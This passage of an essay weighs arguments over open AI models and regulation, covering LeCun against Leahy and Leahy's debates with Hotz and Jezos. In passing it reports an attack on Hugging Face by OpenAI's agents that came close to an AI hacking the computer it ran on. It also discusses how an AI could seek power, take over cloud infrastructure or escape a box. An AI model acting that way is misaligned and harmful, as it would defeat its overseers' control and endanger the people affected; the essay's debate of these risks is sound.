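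LeCun's favorite comparison, with the printing press, has a similar problem. At the UN he likened restrictions on AI to limits on the press in the 15th century and called them "medieval obscurantism". A press copies what people have written. LeCun says that LLMs also mainly pass on existing knowledge, but in the same speech he said they could invent new things "a little bit" in mathematics and in coding, which is the ability an attacker most needs.

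The programmer who blogs as antirez defends open models, though he believes that AI may soon be very dangerous. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while its staff are testing a new model or misjudging how powerful it is. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began this way. It shows that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. This weakens the case for restricting only open models, but not Leahy's proposal, since he wants to stop the laboratories as well.

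### Who would gain from regulation

LeCun suspects that much of the safety argument serves the leading AI companies. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), he wrote that "No one is asking for closed-source AI to be banned," but that some people were lobbying governments to ban or limit open-source AI. Some of them cited military and economic security, he wrote, and others "the fantasy of existential risk". At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported.

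Leahy wants to ban some closed AI. He told the Future of Life Institute that neither Anthropic nor any other private corporation should be building AGI. He accused the AI companies of stalling by calling for more studies, more committees and voluntary commitments, and compared them to the tobacco and oil industries. As an example, he cited a Senate hearing at which Senator Blumenthal quoted an old warning by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the survival of humanity and assumed Altman had meant jobs. By Leahy's account, Altman did not correct him.

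Leahy also rejected the companies' usual defense, that someone less careful will build AGI if they do not. He said that people who reason this way are the ones driving the race, even if each is acting rationally. He said that if he were in their position, he would go to the president, the UN and every newspaper that would listen and ask for help stopping everyone at once.

The charge that Leahy serves the large AI companies is implausible because he campaigns for a law against their main goal. His campaign could still help them by accident. Lawmakers might accept his warnings but reject the ban and pass only rules against publishing weights. The leading companies would then keep building, with fewer competitors. Whether a law amounts to regulatory capture depends on whom it restrains, and Leahy's proposal would restrain the leading companies most.

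LeCun and Leahy are closer on who should control AI than their language suggests. LeCun sees "a big arrogance and superiority complex" in the idea that only a few people can be trusted to control it. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that it would be close to evil for him to build AGI first and impose his choice on everyone else, and that humanity should decide democratically. LeCun would spread the technology widely, while Leahy would let nobody build its most powerful form until people had made that decision together.

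### Open models in 2026

By August 2026 the dispute had reached Washington. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), AI executives were promoting rival plans there that differed on whether spreading powerful AI or containing it would make people safer. The open models had also changed considerably since LeCun's interview with Fridman.

Meta has become far more guarded about its models since it released Llama 2. LeCun told the VivaTech audience that the company's leaders had debated that release every week, and that he had argued hard for it before Mark Zuckerberg agreed. Meta's retreat weakens LeCun's 2024 argument that it could comfortably keep giving its models away, and shows how much his plan relied on one company's decisions. But it also strengthens his warning about concentration, because fewer large American companies now publish their best work.

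The best open models now come from Chinese laboratories and are some months behind the best closed ones. LeCun can point out that an American ban on open releases would not take these models off the internet and would leave other countries more dependent on China for models they can adapt. But he hoped for more diversity than this, and he lists control by a handful of companies in the US and China among the dangers. For Leahy, the short delay means that anyone will soon have access to the abilities that worry the leading laboratories. It also shows that no single country can enforce the limits he wants, so his plan depends on a treaty that China would accept.

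Attackers can download the same models. If gangs that could never train their own models use them for fraud or hacking, that would support Leahy's warning about misuse. It would also be evidence against EleutherAI's old assumption that the users worth worrying about could build their own models anyway. LeCun is less worried. He said at VivaTech that email brought spam and scams, and that people fixed those too. A ban on open weights would remove only some of the models available to attackers, who can also try to misuse closed ones.

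## Leahy's debates with George Hotz and Beff Jezos

Like LeCun, George Hotz and Beff Jezos want powerful AI in as many hands as possible, but neither relies on doubts about how far today's methods can go. Both expect machines to overtake people, and they most fear a government or company having such machines when nobody else does. Leahy debated each of them on Machine Learning Street Talk, Hotz for 90 minutes in 2023 and Jezos for three hours in an episode released on February 3, 2024.

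### Hotz and the chicken farmer

Hotz said in his opening statement that people had changed little between 1980 and 2020, while computers had changed greatly from the Apple II to the modern MacBook. He expected machines to surpass people and keep improving unless a war or some other catastrophe stopped them. He thought politics might change the pace, but could do more about who ended up with the new power. He gave the example of a farmer who rules many chickens because he is cleverer than they are. Size doesn't matter, he argued, since farmers also rule cows. Hotz said he would be in the chickens' position if the authorities let only trusted people have powerful AI.

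He therefore called alignment a political problem rather than a technical one. He said Google and OpenAI were not on his side, but a computer he owned, running software he had developed, would be. He wanted an AI like this at home to protect him from the manipulation and spam he expected other people's AI to soon produce in bulk.

Leahy shared the fear of misuse. He thought a sadist with an obedient superintelligence could cause something worse than extinction, but he doubted that anyone would get an obedient one. He expected that, by default, several superintelligences would fight or bargain among themselves and ignore people, who would matter to them about as much as horses mattered once there were cars. He thought people could solve the problem, but only if they did so before someone built a superintelligence.

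His second point was that cooperation is a technology that people invent and improve. Male chimpanzees from rival bands often fight bloodily when they meet, but Leahy had recently watched a video of a politician screaming in a colleague's face in a parliament, and nobody threw a punch. He hoped that people could design institutions for AI that would give everyone a reason to cooperate and make everyone better off.

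### Somalia and the tiger

Hotz thought that fear of the state had produced this peace. He said that a chimpanzee has a chance in a fight with another chimpanzee, whereas he himself would have none against the FBI. His ideal was "individual sovereignty", in which people could produce their own food, water, electricity and health care without depending on a larger system. People would still be vulnerable, but it would take a crowd to overpower one of them.

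Leahy asked who was less afraid, the typical American or the typical Somali. Hotz said the American was, but that he would rather worry about a neighbor with a rocket launcher than live under a government nobody could resist. Leahy asked why he didn't live in Somalia, then. Hotz answered that a tiger would also rather lie in a zoo eating chopped meat than hunt, and that he was too weak to refuse the meat. He also said America was a better place to build the AI that would design him a spaceship, in which he planned to leave Earth at close to the speed of light.

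Leahy then imagined some tigers who were tired of the wild and agreed to build a zoo together. Hotz had no objection, but said that zoos don't come about that way.

Hotz's choice of home doesn't refute him, since people often choose comfort over something they value more. Somalia is still a problem for his argument, because armed neighbors in a weak state can dominate people as thoroughly as a strong state could. Weakening the state therefore doesn't by itself produce the balance he wants. Leahy's zoo example shows that people could accept limits freely, but a worldwide ban on superintelligence would also bind those who never agreed to it.

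### If everyone had one

Leahy and Hotz agreed on several points. Neither thought GPT-4 could threaten humanity by itself. A system that combined its knowledge with the methods of MuZero, a program that mastered games by practicing against itself, would have alarmed them both. Hotz said that if anyone got near that, "let's stop." Both also wanted people to be free to leave any society they disliked.

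Hotz began by doubting that a powerful AI would seek power, which he thought humans did because of their violent evolutionary past. Leahy replied that nobody tells a chess program to collect queens, but it will swap a pawn for one because a queen can do everything a pawn can and more. His coffee robot example uses the same reasoning. Hotz accepted the argument and said that people would eventually build a system that sought power.

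But Hotz pointed out that seeking power isn't the same as getting it. He said that he sought power himself and people constantly thwarted him. An AI a hundred times smarter than anything else could take over all of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, he argued, but the attack would fail if an equally smart AI were checking Azure's security. He thought that if thousands of AIs pursued different goals, none could remake the world to suit itself.

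This is a good argument against a single AI dictator, but a much weaker argument that people would do well. The rival AIs would check one another's power, but people would benefit only if enough of the AIs cared about or needed them.

Leahy also asked why Hotz's own AI wouldn't manipulate him, and challenged him to make an open model completely immune to jailbreaks. Hotz said he couldn't, but that this was a different problem. He argued that an AI could be on his side and still lose to a cleverer opponent, just as it could try to win a chess game and fail. He also said that nobody could keep a stronger intelligence in a box. According to the MLST podcast's summary of the debate, Hotz thinks truly aligned AI is impossible and Leahy thinks it is achievable.

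Hotz planned to treat his own AI as an equal, lobby for its rights and "hope for the best". He thought it would turn on him only if he held it back. Leahy admired the consistency of this but expected an AI to be indifferent to kindness unless its makers had worked out how to make it care. He said the problem would be solved if somebody showed him how to do that. Distributing AI therefore addresses Hotz's fear of a monopoly but does not solve the problem of controlling it. Hotz more or less conceded this when he said he was ready to die if he could no longer fend for himself.

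### A discovery in the basement

Leahy asked what Hotz would do if the two of them discovered a far better way to build AI in their basement. Hotz said he would publish it on GitHub, the code-sharing site, at once, because otherwise federal agents would come and take it. He didn't believe that one discovery could give anybody a millionfold advantage. He thought tenfold was more likely, and that this would not upset the balance of power. Leahy replied that such advantages multiply. If the system were as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and ran on a small computer, he said, its owners could run a thousand copies and have them improve the design, and the advantage would soon be ten thousandfold or more.

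Publishing would also give the method to people who want humanity dead. Hotz accepted this, as he accepts that terrorists use the messaging app Signal. Leahy said it depended on whether attack was easier than defense, and proposed an extreme case in which anyone could build a universe-destroying device in their kitchen. Hotz said that in that case "we're dead no matter what." Leahy thought people might survive by agreeing not to build it. Hotz said that this would take "some unbelievable degree of tyranny and I'd rather die."

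Leahy asked Hotz whether the two of them could agree not to destroy the planet. Hotz said yes, and thought the agreement could extend to Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 people with whom a person can maintain stable relationships. Leahy thought it could extend much further, and much of their dispute stems from this disagreement. Hotz's best point was that AI, unlike the kitchen device or a nuclear bomb, can do enormous good, so people who joined a pact against it would give up far more and have more reason to cheat.

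Leahy and Hotz came closest to agreeing on limits to computing power. Leahy wanted a temporary cap on the number of calculations, to give researchers a few years to understand the technology. Hotz thought Leahy's proposed limit was far too low and objected that a world without AI wasn't safe either, because it had nuclear weapons. He said critics would fault comma.ai's driving system for causing one accident without asking whether human drivers would have caused five. But he would support barring any organization from controlling more than a certain share of the world's computing power, perhaps 20 percent.

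The car comparison relies on accident statistics, and nobody has such figures for superintelligence. Hotz's cap would let everyone's AI grow more dangerous together, whereas Leahy's would limit what anyone could build but leave ownership of the machines unchanged. Either cap would need an authority able to count the world's chips, and it is odd for Hotz to want one.

### Jezos on growth

Jezos, whose slogan is "accelerate or die", bases his politics on physics. In a 2026 interview on Manifold, a podcast by the physicist Steve Hsu, he said that living things, companies and civilizations survive by predicting their surroundings and capturing free energy, the energy available to do useful work. In his view, those that do this better spread, and those that stand still die out. He considers energy capture a better measure of a civilization's progress than happiness or suffering, which he says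 physics cannot define.

He opposes central control partly because he thinks it slows discovery. He argues that a single planner, however clever, can explore only a few possibilities, while a free market has many searchers working at once. Because breakthroughs come at random, having more minds at work, human or artificial, brings the next one sooner. He also thinks central control is fragile, since anyone who captures the center controls everything. He most fears a world government that bans private AI and uses its own to manufacture the public's consent, and like Hotz, he says he would rather die than live under one.

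In their debate, Leahy pressed Jezos on whether growth was good in itself. A viewer whose views fell between the two camps described the exchange in *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, a post on LessWrong, a forum known for discussing AI risk. By this account, Leahy said he valued puppies, happiness and friendship. Jezos replied that evolution had built friendship into people, and Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought". The viewer thought this a cheap trick, but Leahy had a point, because even if evolution explains why people value friendship, that doesn't tell them whether to give it up for more growth.

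Leahy also asked whether e/acc should want to trigger the collapse of the false vacuum, a hypothetical event in which space itself drops to a lower energy state and destroys everything in it. The viewer called this bad faith. A commenter on the notes defended it by pointing to the Crooks fluctuation theorem, a result in physics that Jezos cites. In simplified form it reads

*P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^σ*

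where *σ* is the entropy a process produces. The more entropy a process produces, the likelier it is compared with the same process run backward. The formula has no exception for outcomes that people would hate, so anyone who takes it as a guide to what is good has to explain where the exceptions come from. Another commenter asked how anybody would harness the energy of a collapsing vacuum, which is a fair reply if the goal is useful energy.

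Leahy's question works only against someone who treats growth as the final measure of good. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes extinction risk seriously and wrote detailed notes on the whole debate, thought Jezos kept changing his mind about whether it was. Jezos would defend a reasonable position, move to a much stronger one and move back, and at least once he admitted that growth was not the only thing he valued. Mowshowitz liked the reasonable position and thought that Jezos, when defending it, asked Leahy some excellent questions that lacked good answers.

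### Should the F-16 be open source?

A little over an hour into the debate, Leahy asked whether the designs of the F-16 fighter jet should be open source. He demanded an answer, then asked whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open source. The viewer found this maddening. Leahy later explained on X, in a post quoted under *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, that he asks such questions to find out which arguments could change an opponent's mind, because there is no point in arguing about an AI's danger with someone who would publish it even if they agreed it was dangerous. He said more than one opponent had taken that position.

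The comparison works as a test of principle. Anyone who would keep the jet's designs secret accepts that openness has limits, and it would be strange for them to give away a machine that draws those designs on request.

The F-16 comparison settles much less about actual AI models. A gang with the plans for an F-16 would still need engines, special alloys, a factory and a pilot, so the comparison overstates the danger of publication for physical weapons. This objection is weaker for hacking, which doesn't require a factory.

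A fighter jet also has few peaceful uses, whereas most people who download a model want it for ordinary work. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 essay, compares users who own their AI to free yeomen and those who depend on a company's rules to serfs, though it concedes that open weights help criminals. Governments keep the F-16 for themselves, so Jezos could agree that its plans should stay secret and still object that treating AI the same way would create the monopoly he fears.

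Soon afterwards, the investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen also spent part of a weekend arguing over open AI, as Confino (2024) reported in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. The headline included the question "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" Comparing AI to the atomic bomb makes the case for secrecy look stronger, but the comparison has the same weakness, because the bomb, unlike AI, had no everyday uses such as writing software or studying for an exam.

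Leahy and Jezos went on to discuss offense and defense. An open letter from August 2026, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, argues that open models let many more people find flaws and develop safeguards. Publishing a jet's blueprints has no similar benefit. How much openness helps defenders depends on the threat. One commenter on the debate pointed out that a machine gun gives an individual little power over a state that has a hundred of them, whereas anyone who can make a deadly, slow-acting virus has a large advantage over the hospitals that must treat its victims one by one. An AI that can help with both kinds of attack is hard to classify as favoring either offense or defense.

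### Rolling the dice

Leahy made his main argument more than two and a half hours into the debate. He said that a civilization that keeps "randomly rolling the dice" with new technology, without ever removing the bad outcomes, will eventually die. If the chance of a fatal accident were 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and the chance of surviving three centuries would be about 5 percent. Large gains in the good years don't help, because a civilization loses them when it dies.

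One defense of Jezos's position is that technology has done far more good than harm since the Industrial Revolution and has not killed everyone yet. This is evidence, but weaker than it seems, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. A better defense is that the odds of extinction aren't fixed, since technology can lower other risks. Jezos gives the example of an asteroid that only an advanced civilization could deflect.

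After about 15 minutes of questions, he agreed that some technologies might need banning. When Leahy called for better policy and institutions, he replied that it was far too early. Leahy asked when the right time would be, and eventually shouted, "You don't have a plan!"

The viewer who took the notes agreed with Jezos, but said it would be time to slow down if an AI told to collect diamonds in Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to doing this, although LeCun attributed the attack to poor security. Waiting for evidence makes sense only if people decide beforehand what would count as evidence, which Jezos did not do.

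Leahy's own plan was hardly more detailed. The episode has a seven-minute chapter on what he would do, followed by more than half an hour on institutions and regulation. He said that his real concern was the stewardship of technology, that AGI was only its most pressing case, and that fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons. He didn't trust today's institutions with anything so powerful, but thought that people could build ones that deserved trust. Jezos also distrusts today's institutions, and concludes that they should have less power. Leahy's position has some difficulty, because a ban would have to come from the institutions that exist now.

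### The charge of violence

After the debate, Jezos accused Leahy on X of grandstanding and then of calling for violence. The second accusation referred to a part of the debate in which Leahy argued that society has to limit competition. He said that people compete with words and products because they have agreed not to kill one another, and that the police enforce this agreement. He illustrated the point with a thought experiment about violence that listeners could take as aimed at Jezos.

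Mowshowitz judged that Leahy had not threatened anyone or urged an attack. In his view, Leahy was describing the social contract and the state's monopoly on violence, the principle that only the government may use force. He still thought the example was a tactical mistake because it was unnecessary and gave Jezos an opening. By Mowshowitz's account, Jezos objected mildly at the time and did not seem worried.

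Others have since faced the same charge. In Shapira's *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, the engineer John Alioto argued, after an attack on Sam Altman's property, that Yudkowsky's words about being willing to destroy a rogue data center had helped create the conditions for it. Shapira replied that any strictly enforced treaty has to work that way. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) distinguishes lawful force from other violence more carefully. Lawful force comes from a few known sources, and people can avoid it by obeying the rules, even unjust ones. The obvious objection is that police shootings still kill people. Both points are true, and Leahy's proposals rely on lawful force. His opponents can fairly say that a ban rests on force, as every criminal law does, but that is different from saying that he wants people to attack them.

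### Manner and motives

Some of the harshest criticism of Leahy's performance came from people who share his fears. One commenter on *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate* thought Leahy was right about everything he said but was embarrassed by what people there called the "headshot comment". Another thought that Jezos had the worse arguments but won because Leahy couldn't handle an evasive opponent in front of an audience, and wanted Yoshua Bengio to take over such debates. Elsewhere on the forum, a user worried that Leahy's taste for culture war would do the cause more harm than good. His defenders answered that he had spent hours looking for the real disagreement while Jezos dodged. The time it took to get a yes or no about banning any technology supports them, but viewers who came to hear the case for AI risk had to wait more than two and a half hours for it.

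Leahy also sees ideology behind his opponents' actions. In *The Compendium*, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues write that "ideologically motivated companies" are racing to build AI smarter than people, with Big Tech backing them and governments getting drawn in. In his earlier debate with Hotz, Leahy was more specific. He described a small minority of e/acc supporters as a death cult who want AI to replace humanity, but said most supporters do not want this.

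Jezos describes the outlook of Leahy's side as a sickness. In *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, he said that he had helped start e/acc because the "doomer mind virus" was making some people depressed or suicidal. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said that physicists can fall into a "doomer rabbit hole", and that understanding the forces behind life and intelligence had pulled him out of his own nihilism. In 2026 he told Manifold that doomers cannot bear uncertainty and want control to feel safe. He accepted that most of them mean well, but warned that any central authority they created would attract "power-seeking parasites".

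Jezos's warning about parasites is the useful part of his argument, and Leahy has to answer it, because it would apply even to a ban run by well-intentioned people. Jezos's other claim, that people who dwell on AI doom make it likelier, is much weaker. He compares it to laboratory work on dangerous viruses, which can leak. The comparison makes sense when researchers have to create a danger to study it, as some AI safety tests may do. But it doesn't show that worrying about a disaster makes it likelier, since engineers study plane crashes without causing them.
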